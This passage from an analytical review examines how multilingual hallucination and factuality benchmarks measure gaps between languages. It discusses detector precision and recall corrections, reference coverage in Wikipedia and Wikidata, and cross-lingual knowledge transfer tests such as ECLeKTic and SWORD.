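In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) made the largest attempt to apply such a correction across languages. They took about 30,000 English training examples containing artificial hallucinations and machine-translated them into 30 languages. With these they trained a version of Llama-3-8B to read a Wikipedia text and a model's answer, and to mark each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. One detector trained on all the languages generally worked better than a separate detector for each.

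To measure its mistakes, they had GPT-4 write answers in every language and insert errors at known places. In Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, people also marked the errors in these answers by hand. The researchers then calculated the detector's precision P, the share of flagged tokens that really were hallucinated, and its recall R, the share of hallucinated tokens that it flagged. If the detector flags H of the N tokens in a new set of answers, the estimated hallucination rate is

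(P × H) / (R × N)

Multiplying by P removes the expected false alarms, and dividing by R adds the expected misses.

For the new answers, GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions about 25,685 Wikipedia articles in the 30 languages. Each article had at least 2,000 characters and a history of collaborative editing. Eleven open-weight models with up to nine billion parameters answered the questions. Their average rates across languages ranged from 7 to 12 per cent of tokens.

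Smaller models hallucinated significantly more overall. This held within the Llama and Qwen families, but the two sizes of EuroLLM did not differ significantly, and the larger Gemma model hallucinated more than the smaller one. Models that officially support more languages also had higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation covers at most six model families, which differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence that adding languages causes hallucination.

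Hallucination rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in well-resourced languages, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens, but not a higher proportion of them. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8 per cent, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8 per cent.

The correction accounts for much of that contrast. In Hebrew, the detector's precision was 83 per cent and its recall only 33 per cent, so the formula multiplies the raw rate by about 2.5. In Sindhi, where recall was 69 per cent, it multiplies the raw rate by about 1.2. Dividing the corrected rates by these factors shows that the detector flagged roughly 6.7 per cent of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9 per cent in Sindhi. Hebrew may have had the most hallucinations, but its top ranking depends on a recall figure from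 artificial errors that no human annotator checked in Hebrew.

Ul Islam and colleagues defend their use of artificial errors by showing that, in the five languages with human labels, estimates based on the artificial labels had a correlation of 0.83 with estimates based on the human ones. However, both sets of estimates use the same counts of flagged tokens, so they would correlate to some extent even if the artificial labels were poor. The German estimates were about a third higher with the artificial labels than with the human ones. The human labels were also not fully independent of GPT-4. Annotators had to reach 40 per cent agreement with GPT-4's labels to join the study, and when several people had marked the same answer, the researchers kept the labels of whoever agreed with GPT-4 most.

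Precision also changes with how common hallucinations are, whereas c and e need not. Suppose a detector catches 75 per cent of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. In a test set where 30 per cent of tokens are hallucinated, its precision is 94 per cent. In ordinary answers where only 5 per cent are hallucinated, it flags 5.65 per cent of tokens, and its precision falls to 66 per cent. Multiplying that 5.65 per cent by the test-set precision and dividing by the 75 per cent catch rate gives an estimated hallucination rate of 7.1 per cent. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 5 per cent because it uses the false-alarm rate instead of precision.

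The choice of languages also limits the finding about resources. Ul Islam and colleagues left out languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, where high rates would be least surprising, because even the best models of the time wrote them badly. The questions differed between languages and may not have been equally hard.

Annotators were instructed to mark a statement as a hallucination if the supplied article neither confirmed nor refuted it, so corrections based on these labels cannot make up for information missing from the reference.

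## Does a gap show a failure of the model or of the reference?

When a model scores lower in Bengali than in English, people tend to conclude that it is less truthful in Bengali. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The questions are comparable, so a model that was equally good in both languages would find them equally hard.
- The recognition rate c is the same in both languages.
- The false-support rate e is the same in both languages.
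- The benchmark treats refusals and irrelevant or unusable answers alike, and they are about equally common in both languages.

If c and e are the same in languages 1 and 2, the gap between them is

S₁ − S₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(c − e)

As long as c is larger than e, the lower score does mean a lower true-claim rate. If c and e differ, the gap has three parts:

S₁ − S₂ = (c̄ − ē)(p₁ − p₂) + p̄(c₁ − c₂) + (1 − p̄)(e₁ − e₂)

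A bar marks the average of the two languages. The first part is model failure, and the other two come from the reference and the checking software. Suppose p is 0.90 in one language and 0.80 in the other, c is 0.95 and 0.70, and e is 0.05 in both. The scores are 0.86 and 0.57. About 8 of the 29 points come from the model and 21 from the lower recognition rate. (Someone who only wants to know how many claims readers can look up needs none of this, because support is what interests them.)

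### The same answers checked against two encyclopedias

The study by Chataigner and colleagues that introduced the term "hallucination gap" is a good test of the premises because it scored the same answers in more than one way. The researchers tested six models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Cohere's Aya 23. For each person and language, they worded the request in three ways, both in the language of the answer and in English with an added instruction such as "in French", for a total of about 332,000 requests. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, split the answers into claims and judged them.

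The table gives average support scores for three pairings of prompt and reference. For the second and third, GPT-4 first translated the answers into English.

| Languages | Native prompt, native edition | Native prompt, English edition | English prompt, English edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.3 | 71.8 | 73.7 |
| High-resource (such as Japanese and Spanish) | 58.5 | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| Medium-resource (such as Arabic and Hindi) | 47.8 | 61.3 | 64.7 |
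| Low-resource (Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili, Javanese) | 44.4 | 47.6 | 56.9 |

Changing the reference while keeping the same prompts removes about four fifths of the gap for high-resource languages, half for medium-resource languages and only 7 per cent for low-resource languages.

The part of the gap that disappears can't simply be attributed to the reference and the rest to the model, because the judge's working language changed along with the encyclopedia, and this changed r and e. The claims also changed, since Mistral split the same low-resource answers into an average of 53 claims in the original language and 34 in translation. English Wikipedia also lacks some true facts, so missing coverage could still explain part of the remaining gap.

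Even in the English row, where the first two columns cover the same answers and the same encyclopedia, the score rises by 1.5 points and the average number of claims falls from 103 to 82. Perhaps the translator also processed the English answers and condensed them. Whatever the cause, this shift means that differences of a point or two between columns are too small to interpret.

### Six models behind one average

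The low-resource average hides large differences between the models. The table shows each model's low-resource score against the two references, and how much higher its English score was.

| Model | Score, native editions | Score, English edition | English lead, native editions | English lead, English edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49.8 | 67.4 | 17.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 48.7 | 57.4 | 21.5 | 16.1 |
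| Llama 3 8B | 46.0 | 54.3 | 23.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 42.2 | 37.8 | 27.9 | 35.2 |
| Aya 23 8B | 41.7 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 41.8 |
| Aya 23 35B | 38.0 | 28.3 | 36.7 | 46.8 |

Changing the reference shrank the gap for three models and widened it for the other three. Llama 3 70B's gap disappeared, so the 17-point gap measured against the native editions is poor evidence that the model was less truthful in those languages. Aya 35B's gap grew to almost 47 points.

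Llama 3 70B can serve as a control for Aya. Both models wrote about the same people, and their answers were translated by the same translator and checked against the same encyclopedia by the same judge. If that process put Bengali or Tamil answers at a 47-point disadvantage, Llama's scores should have dropped too. Most of Aya's gap is therefore probably a failure of the model. The control is imperfect because the answers differed in content, with Llama's translated answers averaging 48 claims and Aya's only 21. The optional penalty for short answers, if the researchers applied it, would also have affected more of Aya's answers.

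The table also gives reason to doubt that e is the same in every language. Three models scored higher against the small native editions than against English Wikipedia. A smaller reference should lower c, so the increase most likely comes from a higher e. Mistral may have accepted many false claims when working in Bengali or Tamil. Chataigner and colleagues tested its judgements only on English biographies, and even there its scores differed from those of human annotators by 9 to 11 points. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume equal performance across languages.

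The spread of the scores supports the same conclusion. If c and e are the same for every model, the difference between two models' scores is the difference in p multiplied by c − e. The answers are the same in both columns, so p should be roughly the same. Yet the models' scores span 39 points against English Wikipedia and only 12 against the native editions, which implies that c − e was about three tenths as large in the native test. The native test ranked the six models in the same order, but it was much worse at separating true claims from false ones.

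### Answers left out of the average

Chataigner and colleagues discarded answers in the wrong language and answers with fewer than 20 distinct words. This removed 5 to 29 per cent of the answers, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The models rarely answered in Javanese or Malay, so the scores for those two languages come from a small and probably unusual share of replies.

Excluding these answers makes sense for estimating how often a model's claims are true, since a biography in English can still be accurate. But someone who asked in Javanese and received English did not get a usable answer, and the score doesn't reflect that. Small changes to the prompt also greatly affected how many answers remained. At first only 22 per cent of the Llama answers to native prompts were usable, but adding the equivalent of "in French" raised this to 88 per cent.

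The wording of a request affected scores more in the low-resource languages than in English. With native prompts and the English reference, one person's score had a standard deviation across the three versions of a request of about 5 points in English and 10 in the low-resource languages.

The prompt language also affected scores. When Aya 35B answered in low-resource languages and was scored against the same reference, it got 52.2 with English prompts and 28.3 with native-language prompts. The model seems to have encoded more facts than it could produce when prompted in Bengali or Tamil. Some of the difference may come from selection, because the two sets of surviving answers differed, though about 84 per cent of Aya's answers survived with either kind of prompt across all 19 languages.

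### Why Swahili did as well as English

Shafayat and colleagues checked every answer against English Wikipedia, so the limited coverage of Swahili Wikipedia can't explain why GPT-4 scored slightly higher in Swahili than in English. If a shortage of text in a language made models less truthful in that language, Swahili should have come last.

Five of the eight models in the study scored at least as high in Swahili as in English. GPT-4o, for example, scored 65 per cent in Swahili and 58 in English. All eight did better in Swahili than in Chinese or Korean. The older GPT-3.5 scored 59 per cent in Swahili and 12 in Bengali.

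One possible explanation is that the Swahili answers were vaguer. The benchmark gives the same credit for "attended a renowned university" as for "attended MIT", so a model can score well by leaving out details it might get wrong. Translation errors changed the average too little to explain the result.

The alphabet may also matter. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, as do English, French, Spanish and German, while Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Bengali do not. Seven of the eight models scored higher in every Latin-script language than in any of the others, and GPT-4o's lowest Latin-script score tied with its highest score in the other languages. A president's name usually looks much the same in Swahili as in English, which could help a model connect the question with what it learned from English text. But Swahili is the only one of the five Latin-script languages with little text, so this explanation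 rests largely on one language.

### One question in twelve languages

Short questions with one answer key for every language avoid several of these problems.

In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built such a test from facts that models had probably read in only one language. They sampled 100 articles from each of 12 Wikipedia editions as they stood in July 2023. Each article had at least 200 characters and 100 views that year, and none had a counterpart in the other 11 editions. For example, only the German edition had an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German.

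Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added details that readers from other countries would need. For example, "Survivor" became "the Israeli adaptation of Survivor". Software then translated the questions, and people checked the translations. This produced 384 questions, each in 12 languages.

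The benchmark has two main measures. Overall success is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly both in the source language, where the article exists, and in a target language. The transfer score counts only questions that the model got right in the source language, and gives the share that it also got right in the target language. Hence

overall success = source accuracy × transfer score

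Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success of the eight models in the original test, at 41.6 per cent. Its transfer score was 65.0 per cent, so it produced about 64 per cent of the facts in their source languages but failed to produce about a third of those in other languages. GPT-4o had a slightly higher transfer score, 67.0 per cent, but produced fewer facts in their source languages. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025) later reported 52.6 per cent overall success and 77.0 per cent transfer for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

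The models could understand the questions. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received the original article in its source language, its overall success rate rose from 34.5 to 94.3 per cent. Naming the source language without providing the article raised it to 41.4 per cent, which suggests that the model had stored some of the missing facts but did not recall them without a cue.

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) ran 20 newer or differently configured models on the same questions. The table gives some of their results, with source accuracy calculated as target accuracy plus the reported gap.

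| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gap | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 8.0 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 10.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9 | 44.5 | 6.4 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1 | 22.6 | 5.5 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 2.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 32.1 | 48.2 |

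Gemma 3 1B had the smallest gap of the 20 models because it answered almost no questions correctly in any language. A small gap can therefore result from low accuracy in every language.

The transfer score can be below 100 per cent even when changing the language makes no difference. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly, s, varies between questions but not between languages. Its expected transfer score is the average of s² divided by the average of s, which is 67 per cent if s is spread evenly between 0 and 1. (Bajpai and colleagues give 43 per cent for this case, but their formula gives 67.) The score would rise if the model became more confident about the facts, still without any difference between languages.

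Their adjusted score is meant to remove this effect. They asked each question ten times per language, plotted how often the model was right in the target languages against how often it was right in the source language, and fitted a line through zero. The adjusted score is the slope of that line, so Gemini 3 Flash's 84.6 means its success rate in the target languages was about 85 per cent of its rate in the source language. By this measure, models have improved much more at transferring reasoning across languages than at transferring facts.

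The adjusted score also varied with script. Across all the models, it averaged 79.1 between languages with the same script and 61.7 between languages with different scripts. For school mathematics problems, which don't require obscure names, the two averages were almost equal.

Grading errors can't easily explain the gap. About a fifth of ECLeKTic's questions ask for a year, which a program can check by exact matching. On those, accuracy was 31.4 per cent in the source languages and 23.1 per cent in the others, and automatic judges gave nearly identical figures. So a real gap remains even when replies aren't graded against an encyclopedia. However, the gap is between a fact's source language and other languages, and the source language may be Hindi, Hebrew or English. ECLeKTic therefore can't show that models are worse in low-resource languages, and its twelve languages don't include Bengali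 or Swahili.

### Whether a missing article means missing text

ECLeKTic measures transfer only if models were trained on little text about a topic in the target languages. Goldman and colleagues state this assumption. They take a missing Wikipedia article as a sign that speakers of the language have little interest in the topic and have written little about it. But newspapers in a language may regularly cover a topic that has no article in that language's Wikipedia.

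The researchers tested the assumption with a second question set, drawn from each edition's most viewed articles. These articles only had to be missing from at least one other edition, and each question was asked only in the languages that lacked the article. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8 per cent, close to its original 65.0. This suggests the results don't depend on obscure topics. It is weaker evidence about exposure, because the second set also treated a missing article as a sign that the model hadn't been exposed to the topic in that language.

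In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) counted how many languages with different scripts had web pages mentioning the main name in an ECLeKTic question. This count correlated poorly with the number of those languages in which the model answered correctly. One Hindi question asked which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a sacred hill in India. They found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet the model answered correctly in almost every language.

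This example is evidence both for and against the benchmark. The correct answers in other languages suggest that the model transferred knowledge between languages, but the mentions in English and Korean show that a language can lack an article on a subject and still have text about it. If exposure predicts so little, it is also harder to attribute wrong answers to a lack of exposure.

Controlling a model's training data gives a firmer answer. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, further trained a model that had been trained on English, using about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the people and places they planned to ask about. Any knowledge of them that the model then showed in Persian had to come from its English training.

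The test had 500 facts. For each one, the model had to prefer the true version of a Persian sentence to four plausible false ones. For an Iranian's birthplace, the false versions named other large Iranian cities. Most of the facts that the model knew in English did not carry over to Persian. Transfer was near chance for Persian-related subjects, which were far rarer in the English text, although the few that appeared frequently in it did better. When the false options were random, the model seemed to know much more, because it could guess that someone with a Persian name was born in Iran.

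Oji and colleagues criticise ECLeKTic for covering only rare or culturally specific subjects, where transfer is least likely. But their own model had only 572 million parameters, and larger models transfer more. Their experiment shows that text in the language itself can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how often current models fail.

### Knowing a fact but answering unreliably

A model that answers a question correctly in Hindi but wrongly in Hebrew may still be able to reach the fact from Hebrew. Piratla and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. If the model can't reach the fact from Hebrew, its Hebrew answers should centre on something other than its Hindi answer. If it can reach the fact but is less sure of it, its Hebrew answers should scatter around the Hindi one.

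Asking the same question repeatedly can show whether a model recalls a fact unreliably in a language or can't recall it at all. Suppose a model correctly gives 1992 as the founding year of the organisation Kreeda Bharati in nearly every Hindi reply, but in only 40 per cent of its Hebrew replies, with the rest spread over many other years. Most Hebrew replies are then wrong, but the most common answer is still right. If the model couldn't recall the year in Hebrew at all, more replies would not help.

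The researchers collected ten replies to each question in each language from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They converted the replies to lists of numbers that represent meaning, averaged these for each language, and measured the distance between the source-language and target-language averages. The distance shrank steadily as they averaged more replies. For about 90 per cent of ECLeKTic questions, the final distance was within the range expected between two correct answers in different languages.

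Another remedy was to add translations of the question to the prompt. With five of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in target languages rose from 49.0 to 54.5 per cent while its source accuracy slipped from 59.9 to 57.6, so the gap fell from about 11 points to 3. (The 11-point starting gap is itself larger than the 6.4 points that Bajpai and colleagues measured for the same model on the same benchmark, so prompts and judges matter here too.)

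A similar pattern appears in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, where Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked two open-weight models 383 ECLeKTic questions in 12 languages. GLM-4.5-Air answered 9 correctly in all 12 languages, 202 in some but not all, and 172 in none. Qwen3-30B answered 6 in all, 156 in some but not all, and 221 in none. Each model therefore failed in at least one language on nearly every question it answered correctly in another. They found that answers varied more from run to run in lower-resource languages, so some of these failures would probably disappear, and others appear, if the questions were asked again.

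The 90 per cent figure probably makes the models look better than they are. Replies in two languages can agree and both be wrong, and years that scatter around 1992 may only show that the model can guess the era of a modern Indian organisation. Some of the remaining 10 per cent came from the benchmark rather than the models. In one question, a translation turned the "Rock Basement" festival into "Rock Cellar", and models answered correctly once given the original name. All twelve languages are fairly well represented in training text, and Piratla and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to others.

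Instability is still a model failure. Most people ask a question only once, and someone who gets the wrong year isn't helped by other replies that give the right one. Instability lowers p just as ignorance does, but developers could reduce it by making models more consistent, without finding more Hebrew text about Indian sports organisations.

### When scarce text harms both

A serious objection to attributing gaps to a weak reference is that a shortage of text can lower both p and c. Adjusting for coverage may then remove part of a real difference in truthfulness.

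The invented languages below show how this happens. For simplicity, e is zero, so S is p multiplied by c.

| Language | Online text | p | c | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | Less | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Still less | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 4 | Least | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

By the formula for dividing a gap, half of the 45 points between languages 1 and 4 come from the model. A researcher who compared the scores with a measure of coverage, such as article length, could easily miss this and conclude that the model was equally truthful in all four languages, because coverage would predict the scores almost perfectly.

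Wikipedia is also part of the training text, so a thin edition can itself cause some of the gaps in the model's knowledge. The Persian experiment supports this part of the objection. It deleted text about a subject from the training data without changing the answer key, and the model did not learn most of the missing facts from English.

It is less clear how strongly the objection applies. Ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between hallucination rates and either the size of a language's Wikipedia or its share of web text, although they left out some of the languages where models were weakest. Swahili's scores don't simply follow the amount of text either. A model's factual accuracy in Swahili may depend more on how often English text mentions a subject, and on how easily the model recognises the subject's name, than on how much Swahili text is online.

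The objection applies less to some adjustments than to others. Dividing S by c in the table recovers the correct p for every language, because c directly measures how many true claims the reference and checker recognised. GPT-4's gap between Spanish and Bengali vanished when annotators checked the same claims against a wider reference, so the change could not have removed a real difference in those claims. Article length and edition size are only stand-ins for c, and they also reflect the model's training.

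Choosing subjects with long articles in every language has the same drawback as using a stand-in. It makes the references more alike, but it also selects people the model has probably read a lot about in each language. If the gap shrinks on such a test, the reason may be that the references are better, that the model knows these people better, or both. The score doesn't measure how a Bengali answer about a less documented person, such as a village teacher, would compare with answers in other languages.

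## Building a ground truth that serves every language

Comparing Bengali fairly with other languages requires a ground truth, the set of labels a benchmark treats as correct, that favours no language. A ground truth is language-neutral if it passes three tests:

- Consistency: the same claim gets the same label in any language.
- Equal recognition: the benchmark recognises true claims equally often in every language, so c does not vary.
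- Shared selection: no single community decides what the benchmark asks about.

A useless benchmark could pass all of these tests of fairness between languages. For example, a judge that accepted every claim would be consistent and would recognise every true claim in every language. Comparable scores therefore also require a false-support rate e that is low and about equal across languages.

### English Wikipedia for every language

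Checking all answers against English Wikipedia nearly passes the consistency test. If a model gives Mistral's birth year as 1889, the claim becomes the same English sentence whether the model wrote it in Spanish or Bengali, and the judge compares it with the same article.

Consistency also depends on having the judge work in one language. Braslavski and colleagues took English claims that human annotators had already checked, translated both the claims and the supporting pages into Chinese, and ran their checker on the result. It gave an average score of 53.9 per cent, compared with 61.7 from the annotators. A Chinese encyclopedia with exactly the same content as the English one might therefore still produce lower scores. (Some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with Chinese, since the researchers don't report how the same checker did on the English originals.)

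English Wikipedia fails the test of equal recognition because it lacks many facts recorded in other languages. The problem is worst for local culture. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 questions in 11 languages about matters such as customs, regional history and idioms. The researchers looked for direct evidence in English for the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43, or 4.7 per cent. They had chosen questions that depend on local knowledge, so this isn't an estimate for everything people ask in Thai or Korean, and the search may have missed some evidence. But an English reference would be of little use for questions like these.

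Choosing the subjects from English Wikipedia as well would fail the selection test, because its editors and their notability rules would determine who could appear.

### Pooling the editions

A benchmark can instead accept a claim if any language edition supports it. Shafayat and colleagues tested this on the human-scored English biographies they had used to compare single editions. They combined the translated articles about each person into one reference text. The average error was close to zero when they pooled the European editions, and when they pooled all the non-English ones. Pooling the Asian editions gave an error of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was lower than for any single Asian edition and almost as low as for the French, Spanish or German edition alone.

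The human scores came from checks against English Wikipedia, so this is good evidence that a pool can stand in for a missing English article, but not that it is more accurate than one. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the successful pools may be comprehensive or may overlap heavily with the English articles.

Simple arithmetic shows why pooling helps. Suppose edition i supports a share dᵢ of a model's true claims, and the editions choose their facts independently. A pool of k editions then supports

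1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₖ)

If three editions independently supported 60, 50 and 40 per cent of the claims, together they would support 88 per cent. Pooling real editions adds less because they tend to record the same basic facts and often contain translations of each other's articles. Pooling also increases the share of false claims that find support. If each of ten editions independently supported 2 per cent of a model's false claims, the pool would support 18 per cent of them.

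Pooling doesn't help with a subject that has only one short article, as Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge. This is true of many subjects known mainly in Bengal, while a Spanish footballer may have articles in dozens of languages. A pool therefore comes closer to equal recognition than English Wikipedia does, but still falls short. It can pass the selection test if designers choose subjects evenly from the editions. A random draw from the whole pool would mostly pick subjects from the largest editions.

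A larger collection of text also makes it harder to find the right passage. Braslavski and colleagues first checked answers about rivers, disasters and cars against one article per subject. They then added the top ten results from Wikipedia's search engine. The table shows average support scores for GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evidence | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one article | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
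| English, with search results | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Chinese, one article | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chinese, with search results | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Adding evidence widened the gap between English and Chinese from 17 to 36 points for rivers and from 26 to 45 for disasters. The size of the gap means little, because the Chinese scores came from a different judge and covered only subjects with a Chinese article. The drop in the Chinese scores themselves is harder to dismiss. Extra pages can't make an article support fewer claims, but the judge read only the five paragraphs that the retriever ranked highest, and in Chinese the new pages probably pushed out more useful ones. A pooled reference needs a judge that can read much more than five paragraphs, or a retriever that works equally well in every language.

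### Searching the web

Kim and colleagues found that web search made judging in Bengali much more accurate. When Gemini judged biographies written by Gemini Pro, its accuracy was 60.6 per cent with eight passages from the native Wikipedia article and 86.8 per cent with Google search results.

They also tried an unverified reference. GPT-4 wrote background notes on each claim from memory, and Gemini judged the claim using those notes and the Wikipedia passages. The published counts give c and e for each method on Gemini's biographies, with the native speakers' internet labels again taken as correct.

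| Language | c, Wikipedia | e, Wikipedia | c, web search | e, web search | c, GPT-4's notes | e, GPT-4's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Arabic | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Bengali | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

With web search, the judge recognised almost the same share of true claims in all three languages, so web search passed the recognition test on these biographies. With GPT-4's notes, the judge did nearly as well in Spanish but much worse in Bengali, presumably because GPT-4 had less information about the people in the Bengali set or produced less of it in Bengali. When a model is the reference, its gaps in some languages become gaps in the ground truth.

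But web search also led the judge to accept many more false claims. It accepted 45 per cent of the false claims in Spanish but only 19 per cent in Bengali. More Spanish text is available online, so a search in Spanish may be more likely to return something that loosely resembles a false claim. As a result, the judge still reported a gap of 5.9 points between Spanish and Bengali, although the native speakers found a gap of only 0.9. By the formula for dividing a gap, the difference in e accounts for 4.6 of the 5.9 points.

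Biographies may also be an easy case. Chen and colleagues gave several models web search results before asking them questions about local culture. GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-lite gained only 4 to 5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5 per cent. The researchers attribute this to search engines indexing local sources poorly and to models failing to use the evidence they receive. Those models were answering questions rather than judging claims, but a judge that searched for the same facts would probably have similar trouble.

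Search results change from day to day, so a benchmark that relies on them has to save the pages. Otherwise a model tested in June and one tested in December may be scored against different references.

### Statements instead of articles

Wikidata stores facts as statements with a subject, a property and an object, rather than as text. One statement might link Gabriela Mistral (the subject) to the Nobel Prize in Literature (the object) through the property "award received". Editors can add qualifiers, such as the year 1945, and references to sources. Wikidata is the most consistent of these references because its identifiers are the same in every language, so whether it contains a statement doesn't depend on the language of the question.

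To test a model, however, researchers have to turn the statements into sentences, which requires a label, or name, for each part of a statement in every language tested. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) started with 788 million Wikidata statements and kept only those that could stand alone as factual sentences and whose subject, property and object all had labels in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese. About 2.1 million statements, or 0.27 per cent, remained.

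They sampled 500 true statements from these and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object, either at random or with something more plausible. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each version as a sentence in all eight languages. Five models then labeled every sentence true or false from memory. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for three of the models, averaged over the four kinds of false statement.

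| Model | Statements | English | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | True | 80 | 85 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False | 72 | 53 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | True | 75 | 72 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | False | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Qwen3-14B | True | 58 | 43 | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | False | 68 | 71 | 77 |

Llama accepted 88.4 per cent of the true statements in Korean, more than in English or German. But it rejected only about 25 to 30 per cent of the false ones, depending on how the researchers had altered them. It answered "true" to most Korean statements, so a test containing only true statements would have made Korean look like its best language of the three. Qwen3-14B had the opposite bias and rejected most Korean statements, true or false.

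Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean, and Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote the sentences. Still, the results give reason for caution about using a small model as a judge. Llama's tendency to accept Korean statements as true would raise both c and e, and a designer who tested it only on true claims would miss the problem.

SWORD also relies on the closed-world assumption. Park and colleagues counted an altered statement as false if Wikidata didn't contain it. If Wikidata didn't record that Mistral worked as a consul, the benchmark would treat "Mistral was a diplomat" as false and mark down a model that accepted it. Such errors should be more common among the plausible alterations than the random ones. They don't seem to dominate the results, since the models did at least as well on the plausible alterations in 59 of 80 comparisons. The risk would be greater for subjects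 with little information in Wikidata.

The label rule excludes most subjects that are known in only one place, and adding Bengali or Swahili would exclude many more. Park and colleagues used it because they wanted subjects that models had probably encountered in all eight languages, which is reasonable for comparing how models treat falsehoods. Of the 426,449 rivers that Braslavski and colleagues collected from Wikidata, 330,789 had an English label and 15,375 had a Chinese one. Designers can fill in missing labels by machine translation, as *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) did for its questions about places such as national parks. That keeps more subjects but brings back translation errors, which matter most for obscure names.

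Structured data does allow finer grading. Braslavski and colleagues compared river lengths in models' answers with those in Wikidata to measure how far off each answer was. They found that Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156, so a model that answered "156 miles" would have had a relative error of 9,650 per cent. Among the 420 little-known rivers whose lengths GPT-5 gave in English, one such mistake in Wikidata would add 23 percentage points to the average error.

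### What Wikidata leaves uneven

Wikidata is not tied to any one language, but its content still reflects the people who contribute to it. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves et al., 2025) reviews 45 publications about gaps in Wikidata. Eleven languages account for half of Wikidata's language-specific content, and most languages have almost none. One of the reviewed studies found that Western artists typically have four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks have nine times as many as non-Western artworks.

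Ripoll and colleagues distinguish gaps that Wikidata's editors create from those that originate elsewhere. They attribute the gender gap mainly to society and to the sources that editors use, but think the gap between Western and non-Western artists probably arises within Wikidata. The distinction matters to editors, who can repair only some of these gaps themselves. But a benchmark that checks claims against Wikidata is equally likely to count a true claim about a Bengali painter as unsupported whether the editors or their sources neglected the painter.

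*FactNet* (2026), by Shen, Lai and colleagues, combines Wikidata with the text of 316 Wikipedia editions. For each of 1.7 billion statements, their software opens the subject's article in each edition and looks for the object in its sentences, tables and infoboxes (the boxes of basic facts beside many articles). It records the exact location of each match so that anyone can check it. A benchmark could use these records to see which editions support a claim without merging their accounts.

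The evidence is spread very unevenly across languages. Five languages account for 63.4 per cent of it, and the 200 languages with the least evidence together account for only 2.7 per cent. About 61 per cent of the facts concern a subject with articles in at least two editions, but the software found evidence in two or more languages for only 32 per cent.

Some of this is a failure of the software rather than the articles. Shen and colleagues estimate that the software misses 17 per cent of the evidence in the best-resourced group of languages and 36 per cent in the least-resourced group. If articles in both groups contained the same facts, c would be 0.83 in the first and 0.64 in the second. Paraphrases cause most of the misses in well-resourced languages, while infobox formats that the software can't interpret are a larger problem in other languages. Human reviewers confirmed 93.8 per cent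 of a sample of the software's reported matches in the best-resourced group and 88.3 per cent in the least-resourced group.

Agreement between Wikidata and Wikipedia may also be circular, because some infoboxes take their contents directly from Wikidata. Shen and colleagues recommend using only evidence from sentences when independence matters. This helps, but it removes some of the most accurate matches, and editors may have copied the sentences from another edition.

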